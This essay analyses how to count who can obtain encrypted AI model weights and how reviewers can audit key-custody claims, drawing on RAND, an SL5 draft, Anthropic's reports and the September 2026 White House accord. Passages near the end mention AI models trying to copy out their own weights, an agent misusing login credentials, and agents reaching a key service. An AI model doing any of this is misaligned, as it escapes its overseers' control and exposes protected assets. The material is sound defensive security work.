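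The draft requires two authorised people for sensitive operations, especially those involving the weights or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, an employee who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. The developer can enforce the two-person rule with an approval system or with split knowledge, in which each person knows only part of a secret. Split knowledge seems safer for keys, because an administrator who might be able to switch off an approval system can't learn the rest of a key by changing a setting.

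Thiergart and colleagues clearly don't regard ciphertext as harmless. The draft requires specially protected cabling, with hardened conduit and alarms, for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, including encrypted traffic between buildings. US government rules for secure rooms require such cabling only when the traffic is unencrypted.

For connections between sites, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Even then, according to the draft, a long-distance connection may not withstand an attack by a state. The draft therefore doesn't allow direct network connections between Weight Enclaves at different sites, and anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks under physical protection. The draft acknowledges that this might make it impossible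 to train one model across several sites.

These precautions would be excessive for most companies, and a developer that adopted them would have to treat the backup engineer as a risk even though he has no key.

The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being listed doesn't necessarily mean endorsement. The draft therefore isn't evidence of what either company does with its own keys.

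### What Anthropic has published about its own weights

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3. It said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights and preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In the accompanying report, Anthropic describes the security measures as protection against attackers who don't work for states, and concedes that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

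Two-party authorisation for the weights protects them much better if it also covers changes to the key policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version current in May 2025, set out the standard behind these protections. It listed encryption among the access controls expected of the company, along with physical security, access management and "weight access minimization". The list does not specify how strong the encryption should be or who should control the keys.

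The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a newer list of ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary for security specialists. The controls include two-party approval for weight access, limits on outgoing data and restrictions on where in the cloud the weights may be stored. None concerns encryption, encryption keys or confidential computing. The "hardware security keys" on the list are devices that employees use to sign in.

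The August list doesn't show whether Anthropic encrypts its weights or who controls the keys. The ten controls on it are presumably a selection, since Anthropic had more than 100 in 2025 and its February 2026 risk report has a section headed "Notable security controls".

Some of the ten controls would also help protect a key. Anthropic makes employees with privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour, and it rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. If those accounts include the ones that can edit key policies, a thief who steals a signed-in session has at most an hour to use it. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, and according to ai.rud.is, the public version doesn't identify which six, so an outsider can't tell whether two-party approval has exceptions.

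The same report puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of exploits outside the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them. The published controls are therefore not a promise that a determined key administrator couldn't get the weights.

### Protecting users' data and protecting weights

Anthropic's most detailed public work on keys is the paper it wrote with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The paper proposes a design for confidential inference, which means running a model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). It does not describe how Anthropic serves its models. Irregular calls confidential computing "a promising technology" for securing weights and describes the paper as a step towards future systems.

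Irregular also explains that such a system can keep users' prompts private and the model owner's weights secret. The cloud company that runs the machines wants to assure users and the owner that it can't see the prompts or the weights.

A developer could run its chat service in TEEs and prove to users that its staff can't read their conversations. The same staff might still have the plaintext weights on a research server, or control the key that decrypts the stored weights. An announcement about private AI processing therefore isn't evidence that fewer people can get the weights, unless the developer also explains what happens to the other copies.

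TEE.fail and similar attacks showed that data inside a TEE can be exposed, so Irregular overstates the protection when it writes that data and weights there remain "completely invisible to the outside world".

### Do published limits cover encrypted copies and key administrators?

RAND's limits for level 3 are the most specific published. They allow up to 100 people to run code on the weights, 50 to work with them directly and 20 to make copies. But RAND doesn't say whether a copy of the encrypted file counts as a copy of the weights.

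If holding an encrypted copy counts as access, the backup engineer and everyone else who can duplicate the storage count toward the limit of 20 people. A developer with a large backup team might fill all 20 places with people who can't decrypt anything. If encrypted copies don't count, the developer could let hundreds of people copy the file and still report that it was within the limit.

An engineer who manages encryption keys but can't reach the storage doesn't clearly belong to any of the three groups. However, RAND defines "sensitive interactions" to include access to any code or configuration files that affect the system's security, and a key policy fits that description well. At level 3, security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect. RAND therefore calls for oversight of people who edit key policies but doesn't clearly limit their number.

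Nobody has permanent access at level 3, and employees have to renew their permissions periodically. The number of people with current permission might be close to zero on a Sunday, even if 50 could renew theirs on Monday. RAND's figures therefore make more sense as limits on how many people are eligible for access.

Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this better. It counted anyone in the company as a sophisticated insider if they had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request time-limited access. Including people who can request access brings the definition close to effective access. But it refers to systems that "process" weights, and it isn't obvious that a backup store does. A KMS handles the data key but never the weights, so an engineer who manages keys might fall outside the definition even if they could give themselves permission to decrypt the weights.

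The policy used this definition to decide which attackers were out of scope, not to count people, but it still led to a public argument about who is an insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the term can't reasonably include employees of Amazon or Google, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. If so, the exclusion for insiders doesn't apply to them, and Anthropic had committed to protecting the weights from them. The essay also considers whether the cloud companies might still be out of scope, because the policy excluded about ten highly capable non-state organisations and they might be among those.

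On another reading, data-centre companies fall into a separate category, third-party environments, for which Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the standard. That seems a sensible way to manage suppliers, but it doesn't settle whether a cloud engineer who could reach both the encrypted file and the KMS has access to the weights.

The SL5 draft does not limit how many people may have access. It requires a developer to assign every position a sensitivity level, based on access to the most capable models and to "security-critical infrastructure". A key service is surely part of that infrastructure, so a key administrator would need vetting even if he had never been able to open a weight file. Thiergart and colleagues also list secrets alongside the models as information the whole system has to protect. Of these documents, the draft comes closest to treating control of a key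 like access to the weights, though it leaves a separate framework to define the sensitivity levels in detail.

More general checklists don't help much with counting who has access to the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes hardware-based encryption in storage and regular backups in secure locations among its controls for model weights, but it doesn't say who should hold the keys or whether the people who make the backups count as having access.

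## How does the number of people with access change with the rule used to count them?

A developer that wants to report how many people have access to its weights could use any of four rules:

- Under the file rule, a person counts if they can read the stored weight file, encrypted or not.
- Under the key rule, a person counts if they have the right to decrypt.
- Under the two-rights rule, a person counts only if they have both permissions.
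- Under the effective-access rule, a person counts if they could obtain the plaintext weights, including by changing a policy or reading a server's memory.

The same developer could report 400 people under one rule and 40 under another without changing anyone's permissions.

### The case for and against each rule

The file rule needs only the list of storage permissions, so it is quick to apply and easy for someone else to repeat. It also doesn't assume that the encryption will hold, which matters because everyone who copied the file will have the weights if the data key leaks years later. But the count is the same whether one person or a thousand can decrypt the file, so it wouldn't change if a developer tightened control of its keys. The rule also leaves out people who can read the weights in a server's memory but can't open the storage.

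Counting only the people with permission to use the key makes most sense if a thief already has the encrypted file, because that permission is then the last barrier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make a similar assumption, since the attacker in their threat model may completely control the storage that holds the encrypted weights. But under this rule, an administrator who can add himself to the list of key users doesn't count until he does so.

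The two-rights rule gives the number of people who could decrypt the file now, with no preparation. It leaves out the backup engineer and the key engineer, which is fair as long as neither can produce usable weights alone. But the count applies only to a single moment, and either engineer may be able to grant themselves the missing permission within hours.

The effective-access rule comes closest to showing who could leak the weights, which is what most people want to know. The main objection is that a reviewer can't simply look up the answer in a list, but has to trace policies, roles and machines, and two careful reviewers may disagree. Without a clear limit, the rule could also count almost everyone at the company, because a clever employee might find a flaw in any system and a chief executive can tell anyone what to do.

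### A test for effective access

The limit can come from a person's own permissions. A person has effective access if, by steps that their own permissions allow, they can do one of two things:

- reach the weights in plaintext
- reach both the ciphertext and a way to decrypt it.

"Permissions" here includes the power to change other permissions, take on a role, alter the software that an account runs, or enter a room where the servers are. An engineer who manages keys and can edit the storage permissions therefore counts as having access, but a backup engineer who can't use the key or influence who can use it does not. Someone who kept a data key from an old job already has a way to decrypt the file and needs only to obtain it.

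Being able to give an engineer orders doesn't make the chief executive count, because the engineer can refuse. An employee who would first have to discover an unknown flaw doesn't count either. The security team has to worry about such employees, but no one can say how many there are.

A reviewer should count everyone who can use a known way around a control. RAND (2024) calls for changes to sensitive code to have at least two approvers and warns that this rule must not be open to bypass, such as through a "force submit" feature or direct access to files that avoids the usual tools. If an approval system has such a feature, everyone who can use it can act alone.

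Many companies let employees request access when they need it. An employee who needs a second person's approval, as at Anthropic, doesn't have effective access alone, as long as the approver can refuse and nobody can skip the approval. The section on weight security in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report doesn't give the number of people who can make or approve such requests.

The test also needs a time limit. RAND suggests that an approved researcher could run any code on the weights but take out only 1 gigabyte of results a month, with the number of such accounts capped at, for example, 50. A two-terabyte model compressed to four bits per weight takes up 500 gigabytes. One researcher would need 500 months, or nearly 42 years, to take it out, so it would be unreasonable to count that person. All 50 working together would need ten months. RAND also calls for a limit on everyone's combined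 output, which would have to be far below 50 gigabytes a month to prevent the group from taking out the model that quickly.

A developer might count a person as having access if they could get a usable copy of the weights within two years. The period is a matter of judgement, but the developer should publish it with the count.

### Counting the people at an invented developer

The following example shows how much the choice of rule matters. All the figures are invented. A developer encrypts its weights before uploading them and runs the model on ordinary servers. Its staff have these permissions:

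- 400 people can read the encrypted files.
- 60 people have the decrypt right, and 40 of them can also read the files.
- 15 people can change the key policy and can also reach the files. Five of them are among the 40.
- 70 people can read the memory of the machines that serve the model. Twenty of them already count through one of the other routes.

The example assumes that the 15 policy editors are all among the 400 file readers, and that each can change the policy without anyone's approval. It assumes that the 20 people who have only the decrypt right can't get the files, and that the 50 memory readers who aren't already counted have no permission on the files or the key. It also assumes that there are no forgotten plaintext copies, no former employees with saved keys, and no one at the cloud company who can get the weights. A real developer would have to check each of these assumptions.

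The file rule gives 400 people, the key rule 60 and the two-rights rule 40. For effective access, the reviewer starts with the 40 and adds the policy editors who aren't already among them:

40 + (15 − 5) = 50

She then adds the people who can read memory, again leaving out those already counted:

50 + (70 − 20) = 100

Half of the 100 people are on neither the list of file readers nor the list of key users, so a reviewer who compared the two lists would not find them.

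She also needs names, because the group sizes don't show how much the groups overlap. If 40 people had both rights, 15 could edit the policy and 70 could read memory, the number of people with access could be anywhere from 70 (if the largest group contained the other two) to 125 (if nobody was in more than one group).

The estimated risk of a leak depends on whether 40 or 100 people are counted. Using Nevo's illustrative 98% chance that any one person does not leak the weights, the chance that nobody leaks them is about 45% with 40 people and 13% with 100. The same formula gives 0.03% for the 400 people who can read the files, which is far too low because 350 of them cannot decrypt what they can copy.

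None of those 350 people has effective access alone, and neither do any of the 20 people who have only the decrypt right. But any one of the 350 could work with any one of the 20 to get it, which makes 350 × 20 = 7,000 possible pairs.

### The same developer with attested key release

Now suppose the developer moves the model into trusted execution environments (TEEs) and has the key service release the data key only to approved software. Nobody has a personal decrypt right any more, and nobody can read the memory of the serving machines. The 400 people can still read the encrypted files.

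The 15 people who control the key policy remain, because any of them could rewrite the key-release rule and have the key sent to himself. Another route is now open to the 8 people who can approve or sign software, since they could let in a program that copies the weights out. Three of the 8 are also among the 15. If each of the 8 can act alone and can get the program to run on the encrypted file, the number with effective access is

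15 + (8 − 3) = 20

This assumes that training also takes place inside TEEs. If the developer still trains its models on ordinary machines, and 30 people can read the memory of those machines, 6 of whom already count, the total is

20 + (30 − 6) = 44

| Rule | Ordinary servers | Attested release, with training in TEEs | Attested release, with training outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| File rule | 400 | 400 | 400 |
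| Key rule | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-rights rule | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective-access rule | 100 | 20 | 44 |

Under the key rule or the two-rights rule, the developer could announce that nobody has access to its weights even though 44 people could each obtain them. Under the file rule, it would seem to have achieved nothing, although it has more than halved the number of people who could leak the weights alone. It has also eliminated the 7,000 pairs, because the 20 people who had only the decrypt right no longer have it.

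The developer can also use this result to decide what to do next. If it required two of the 15 to agree on any policy change and two of the 8 to agree on any new program, none of the 20 people in those groups could use these powers alone. The total would fall by only 14, from 44 to 30, because 6 of the 20 can also read the training machines' memory. If the developer also moved training into TEEs, no one could act alone.

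Even then, some pairs of people could get the weights. The group of 15 contains 105 pairs and the group of 8 contains 28. Three pairs are in both groups, so there are 130 different pairs. RAND's fourth security level addresses a similar problem with physical access. At that level, one or two people should not be able to reach the protected machines without further approval. A developer that worries about spies recruiting several employees should report how many people would have to collude, as well as how many could act alone.

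### Is one number enough?

A single number is easy to understand and to compare from year to year. A board can set a limit on it, and the developer can't distract anyone by pointing to whichever of several figures has improved. If a developer publishes only one figure, it should be the number of people with effective access, because that is closest to the number who could leak usable weights.

But one number hides differences that affect what the developer should do. In the invented case with training outside TEEs, it would be more useful to publish three figures:

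| Category | Invented figure | What could go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can read the ciphertext | 400 | A copy taken today opens if the key leaks or the cipher fails | Fewer readers, and re-encryption after a suspected theft |
| People with effective access | 44 | One person leaks usable weights | Fewer people, and less plaintext outside TEEs |
| Of those 44, people who control the release rule | 20 | One person lets in someone else, or a program that copies the weights | Two-person approval and a delay before changes take effect |

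Adding these figures together would count some people more than once, because the 20 are part of the 44 and some of the 44 can also read the ciphertext.

The people who control the release rule should be counted separately because they have to change a policy or approve a program before they can get the weights, and other people can see the change as it happens. For its fourth security level, RAND recommends at least 24 hours between the proposal of a change to the code that handles the weights and its approval, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't push it through overnight. This delay wouldn't stop someone who can already read the weights in a training machine's memory.

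These controllers may include employees of other companies. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which the company that supplies the confidential-computing software normally has no model keys, but may have them if it also runs the key-release service. A count of only the developer's employees could therefore be too low.

RAND sets separate limits at its third level, which is a precedent for publishing several figures. Separate figures also help a developer decide whom to monitor most closely. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for closer monitoring of staff at the higher sensitivity levels, which would be difficult for a developer that knew only the total number of people with access.

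Publishing three totals seems unlikely to help an attacker much. A spy would learn far more from the names of the people with access or from employees' professional profiles. More detail could help an attacker, though, and RAND recommends that developers at its fourth level treat important details of their weight security as sensitive. A developer that is still worried about the totals could publish ranges, such as "between 25 and 50", and give the exact figures to someone it trusts.

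### How could a developer game the count?

The developer could easily appear to satisfy the file rule. It could take 390 people off the storage list, leaving only 11 names, and still let those 390 people copy the ciphertext through a shared account. RAND's first level forbids shared accounts, but a reviewer who counts accounts instead of people might not notice one.

Copies outside the official storage cause a similar problem. RAND accepts that a company at its second security level may have untracked copies on its internal network, for example because a researcher moved the weights to another server. It wants the company either to prevent copies that break its security rules or to search for them regularly. A developer that counts only the people who can read its official storage has a reason not to search thoroughly.

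A developer could lower the count under the key rule by moving the decrypt right from 60 people to one automated account whose software they can all change. The count would fall to zero, yet all 60 could still have the account decrypt the weights for them. The developer might do this for a good reason, such as keeping better logs, and report the zero without meaning to mislead anyone.

The two-rights rule is probably the easiest to game. The developer could remove the 40 people's permission to read the files on the morning of the count and restore it that evening. If the 40 can restore the permission themselves, they still have effective access all day, and the true total remains 100.

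Short-lived permissions can produce the same effect without any intention to deceive. Suppose a different ten people get both rights each week. On any day the two-rights rule counts ten people, but over a 13-week quarter 130 people have been able to decrypt the weights, and any of them could have kept a copy. A developer should therefore report how many different people qualified at some point during the period, as well as how many qualified on the last day.

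The effective-access rule is harder to game by moving permissions around, because anyone who can move them back still counts. Its main weakness is that a developer could lower the count by choosing favorable assumptions. It could count a two-person approval as a real barrier even when the second person approves everything within seconds, leave out contractors and the cloud company's staff, or set a time limit so short that nobody qualifies.

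The developer could also choose a convenient model to count. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists 19 Claude models or groups of versions, and also mentions fine-tuned and internal models. Customers could use Anthropic's main commercial models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as its own service. If such a company counted only the people with access to its newest model in one cloud, the count could be correct but omit people who can reach the same weights in another cloud. A published count should name the models, locations and organisations it covers.

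A low number can also be a bad sign. A developer could reduce its total from 44 to 4 by transferring the other 40 people's powers to four administrators. If each of the four can act alone and nobody reviews their work, the developer has fewer people to watch but has lost most of the colleagues who might have noticed a theft. The number is most useful when the developer also states which of these people need someone else's approval to act.

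A headcount leaves out software that works on its own. Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models that might try to copy out their own weights as a distinct kind of insider threat. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that most employees who used its coding agent let it change code and run simple commands without approving each action. It also found that its model very rarely used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. An agent working through the account of one of the 44 people can take many of the same steps as that person without adding to the headcount.

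If a developer replaced ten administrators with automated agents, its count of people with access could fall by ten while ten accounts kept the same powers. The developer should separately list the automated accounts that can reach the weights, and apply the access test to everyone who can give those accounts instructions or change their software.

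## How could an outside reviewer check a claim about key custody?

A developer that runs its model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) may announce that no employee can decrypt the weights. The hypothetical developer in the previous section could have announced this even though 44 people could each obtain them. An outside reviewer therefore has to ask what the claim covers. "No employee" should include contractors and anyone who controls an automated account, "can" should include anything a person could do by changing a setting, and "the weights" should include every copy, even one the developer has forgotten.

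No single piece of evidence covers all of this:

| Evidence | What the reviewer can learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of weight copies and keys | Which files and keys the claim covers | Copies that nobody listed |
| Exported key, role and storage policies | Who could decrypt on the day of the export | Later edits |
| Logs of decrypt calls and policy changes | Who used the key, and who changed the rules | Powers that nobody has used |
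| Signed statement from the hardware security module (HSM) | Whether the wrapping key can leave the device | What happened to the data keys |
| Requests that the key service should refuse | Whether the rules work in practice | Routes that nobody tried |
| Rebuilt software and a public log of approvals | Which programs can obtain the key | Flaws that the code review missed |

### Listing the copies and the keys

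The inventory should list every copy of the weights, the data key that decrypts it and every wrapping key that protects that data key. The developer writes this list, so the reviewer needs a way to find omissions, and storage bills are a good start. If the developer pays for 9 petabytes and the inventory accounts for 6, the other 3 could hold 1,500 copies of a two-terabyte model. Someone has to check what is stored there, though most of it is probably training data.

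She can also ask the developer to take short stretches of the real weights and search its storage for the same bytes. The developer's staff should run the search while she watches, so that she doesn't gain access to the weights herself. The search will find exact plaintext copies, but it will miss a copy compressed to four bits per weight, because the bytes are different, and any copy on a disconnected disk.

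The key-management service (KMS) has no record of such copies either, since nobody needs a key to open them.

### Working out who could reach a decrypt right

To trace who could decrypt the weights, the reviewer needs the key policy, any grants, the cloud account's general permissions, the rules on who can take on each role, and the storage permissions. She also needs the company directory, because a policy may name a group without listing its members. She should export these records herself through a read-only account, since a summary from the developer might leave out a permission that matters.

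A large company has too many accounts and roles to trace by hand. A policy simulator can test one request at a time, but the answer may depend on the caller's role, network address and attestation, and nobody can try every combination. A better tool turns the policies into logical formulas and searches for a counterexample. It looks for any request *r* such that

Allowed(*r*) and not Approved(*r*),

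where Allowed means that the policies permit the request, and Approved means that it comes from a TEE running approved software. If no such request exists, the claim is correct for that set of policies. If one does, the tool prints it. It might find that an old role for restoring backups can decrypt without any attestation, as long as the request comes from the office network.

The tool analyzes only the policies, so the reviewer also needs to check the permissions on the company's code to see who can change the software that runs under an account with the right to decrypt.

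An export is also out of date as soon as someone edits a policy. Suppose an administrator gives himself a decrypt right, uses it, and removes it ten minutes later. A reviewer who exports the policies at one random moment in a 90-day quarter has less than one chance in 10,000 of catching him.

A reviewer can check the claim much more thoroughly with two exports of the key policies and a log of policy changes. She starts from the first export and applies each logged change in order, which gives her the policies at every moment between the two exports. If the final result doesn't match the second export, the log is incomplete.

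### What the logs can show

The KMS log should record which account requested each decryption, when, and whether the request succeeded. If only approved software can decrypt the weights, every successful request should match a server loading the model. Suppose the servers loaded it 200 times in a month, with one request each time, but the log shows 203 successful requests. The extra three may have come from servers that crashed while starting, but the developer should be able to show which ones.

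The reviewer should have a program compare every request with the server records. Auditors often check a sample instead, which can catch common faults but is likely to miss a theft that needs only one request. If one request in 10,000 was a theft, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it.

The reviewer also has to find out who can edit the log or turn it off. If the key administrator can do either, a clean log is poor evidence that he did nothing. The developer can send the log to a separate account with different administrators, and include in each log file a hash of the previous one, so that deleting a file leaves a visible break.

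A reviewer needs both the logs and the key policies. Even a complete log shows only what people did, so it won't show that an administrator can edit the key policy if they have never done so. The policies are better evidence of that kind of ability.

### Can the key leave the HSM?

Some HSMs can sign a statement about a key they hold, using a signing key that the manufacturer has certified. PKCS #11, a widely used standard for communicating with HSMs, distinguishes between a key that can't leave the device now and one that has never been able to leave. The reviewer wants a key that has never been able to leave, because an administrator could have copied out the other kind before locking it. She also wants confirmation that the device generated the key, because another copy may exist if someone imported it.

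Many HSMs can back up their keys, in encrypted form, to another device of the same make. These backups may include keys marked as unable to leave the device, so the reviewer should ask how many backup devices exist and who can restore from them.

Azure's key release works only with exportable keys, so this kind of proof isn't possible there and the reviewer has to rely on the release policy. With other cloud services, the proof covers the wrapping key but not the data keys.

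### Requests that the key service should refuse

The reviewer should test the key policy as well as read it. The test should use the real wrapping key, since that is the key the policy protects, but it doesn't need to put the real weights at risk. The developer can encrypt a harmless file with a new data key, then encrypt that data key with the same wrapping key. If the KMS wrongly grants a request, it releases only the key to the harmless file.

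The KMS should refuse in each of these cases:

- A key engineer asks for decryption from his own account.
- Someone changes one line of the serving program, runs it in a genuine TEE and asks for the key.
- An old version of the program, which the developer withdrew because of a flaw, asks for the key.
- The current program asks from a TEE in debug mode.

In a further test, one administrator tries to change the policy without a colleague's approval.

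The approved program then has to succeed with the same file. Without that check, the refusals might only mean the KMS was offline or the tester mistyped the request.

Bartock and colleagues divide key release between an attestation service, which checks the hardware's evidence, and a "relying party", which decides what to release. The reviewer should test that the two work together, for example that the relying party withholds the key when the attestation service reports out-of-date firmware. In their draft, the protection against privileged software depends on the machine being patched and on attestation confirming its settings.

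These tests can disprove the claim but not prove it, since there may be a route that nobody thought to try. The developer also shouldn't know the test date in advance, because an administrator could tighten the policy beforehand.

### From an approved measurement back to the source code

With attested key release, the approved list largely determines who can get the weights, but the list contains only measurements. If the developer's builds are reproducible, the reviewer can connect each one to code that someone has read:

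1. She gets the source code that the reviewers read, along with the build tools and instructions.
2. She builds the program on her own machine and calculates its measurement.
3. She exports the list of approved measurements directly from the key service, and from any separate store of reference values that it uses.
4. She checks that every measurement on the list matches a program she has built.
5. She sends a fresh nonce to a running server and checks that the measurement in its attestation is also on the list.

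Suppose the list contains three measurements. One, 3f9a...c2, matches the current program, and another matches the previous version. The third is the all-zero value of debug mode, which someone may have left there after a test. A reviewer who checked only the running server would have found nothing wrong.

Matching measurements show that the reviewer has the right source code, but she still has to judge what it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the model's owner to be able to audit the weights' path through the program, to make sure the program doesn't duplicate, log or copy them outside the protected area. The reviewer can do the same by following the weights from decryption onwards and examining every place where the program writes to a disk or a network.

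The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires all code that runs near the weights to pass testing and be signed before deployment. The draft also has a two-person rule, so a reviewer could ask for the test record, the signature and the names of the two people behind each approval. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that many auditors already know.

### A public log of approved software

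Between two reviews, an administrator could approve a program that copies the weights out, let it run for an hour, and then remove it from the list of approved programs. A public append-only log would make this hard to hide. The developer adds an entry for each program it approves, anyone can read the entries, and nobody can change or remove one without being noticed.

Such a log usually relies on a hash tree. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing any old entry changes the root. A reviewer who saved last month's root can ask for a short proof that the current log still contains everything the old one did. Proving that an entry is in the log takes about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

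The log doesn't help if the administrator can approve a program without logging it. The key service therefore has to refuse any program without proof of a log entry, and the administrator must not be able to remove this requirement. To ensure that, the key service could run in its own TEE, with the requirement built into its measured software. Apple uses a similar rule for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its AI features. It publishes the software's measurements in an append-only log, and customers' devices send data only to servers running software whose measurements are in the log.

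The log's operator might also show one version to the key service and another to the public. To prevent this, independent organisations can sign each new root, and the key service can reject any root that has too few signatures.

By the time anyone reads the log entry approving a new program, the program may already have the key. The 24-hour delay that RAND recommends for code changes would help if the key service refused any program whose log entry was less than 24 hours old. The developer doesn't have to publish its source code for this to work. An outsider who sees an unexplained measurement can ask what it is, and a reviewer with access to the code can check the answer.

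### What NCC Group found about AWS's Nitro System

The developer's own records contain little information about what the cloud company's staff can do, so a reviewer usually depends on an assessment the cloud company has commissioned. AWS hired the British security firm NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to review the design of its Nitro System, according to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023). The review focused on specific claims about the security of Nitro's APIs, the interfaces through which software and staff operate the system. The work ran into early 2023, and NCC Group published the report that May.

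AWS quotes NCC Group as finding, "as a matter of design", "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" AWS's security claims. One of those claims is that AWS employees have no mechanism for logging in to the computers that host customers' virtual machines. If that is right, an AWS technician can't log in to a host and read a developer's decrypted weights from memory.

The finding applies only "as a matter of design", though. A design review can show that the plans contain no way in, but finding a mistake in how AWS built or configured a particular server would take a different kind of test. Redford and Kuan, who prepared the report, state that using NCC Group's services doesn't guarantee that a system is secure or that nobody will break into it. The finding about Nitro also isn't evidence about AWS's key service.

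The report is also more than three years old, and a developer may be renting newer machines. A reviewer should ask AWS which of those machines the 2023 findings apply to and whether it has a later assessment for the rest. She would need equivalent evidence from every other cloud company that holds the weights.

### The auditors due by December 31, 2026

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new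 regulatory requirements.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

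Neither the four layers nor the December commitments, as reported, mention encryption keys or who can obtain the weights. The accord's controls concern what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which an auditor could do without examining a key policy.

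There is still a case for including keys, because none of the controls would apply to a stolen copy of the model. The companies also promised to keep their models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways, and an AI agent might get into a key service. An auditor therefore has good reason to check which automated accounts can request the key.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A firm that helped design a developer's key service shouldn't certify it. Desai also warns that customers may take a favourable report on a narrow subject as approval of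 the whole system. A report that covered only the list of key users, for example, could make the claim "no employee can decrypt the weights" seem much better supported than it is.

More than 100 researchers and others had proposed stricter terms eleven days before the accord. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The second condition would probably exclude a cloud company that rents servers to the developer. The letter also calls for evaluators to be open about their methods and the nature of their access, so readers of a report on key custody could learn whether the reviewer exported the policies herself or saw only a presentation.

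Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October it began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and will publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which include sections on the security of the weights. Anthropic says it made the arrangement because publishing some safety information would help malicious actors, but outsiders can see that information and report their conclusions.

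That reasoning fits key custody well, since an evaluator could read the full key policy and publish only how many people could obtain the weights acting alone. But employee-level access doesn't automatically include the key policies, since most employees presumably can't read them. The terms of access would have to give the evaluator a right to see the policies, the logs and the list of approved software, and to say publicly if the company refused.

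A single audit would soon be out of date. Desai mentions a new service from two assurance organisations, the AICPA and AIUC, that combines a conventional audit of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. An auditor could repeat the tests of a key service on the same schedule and check the log of policy changes for the months in between.
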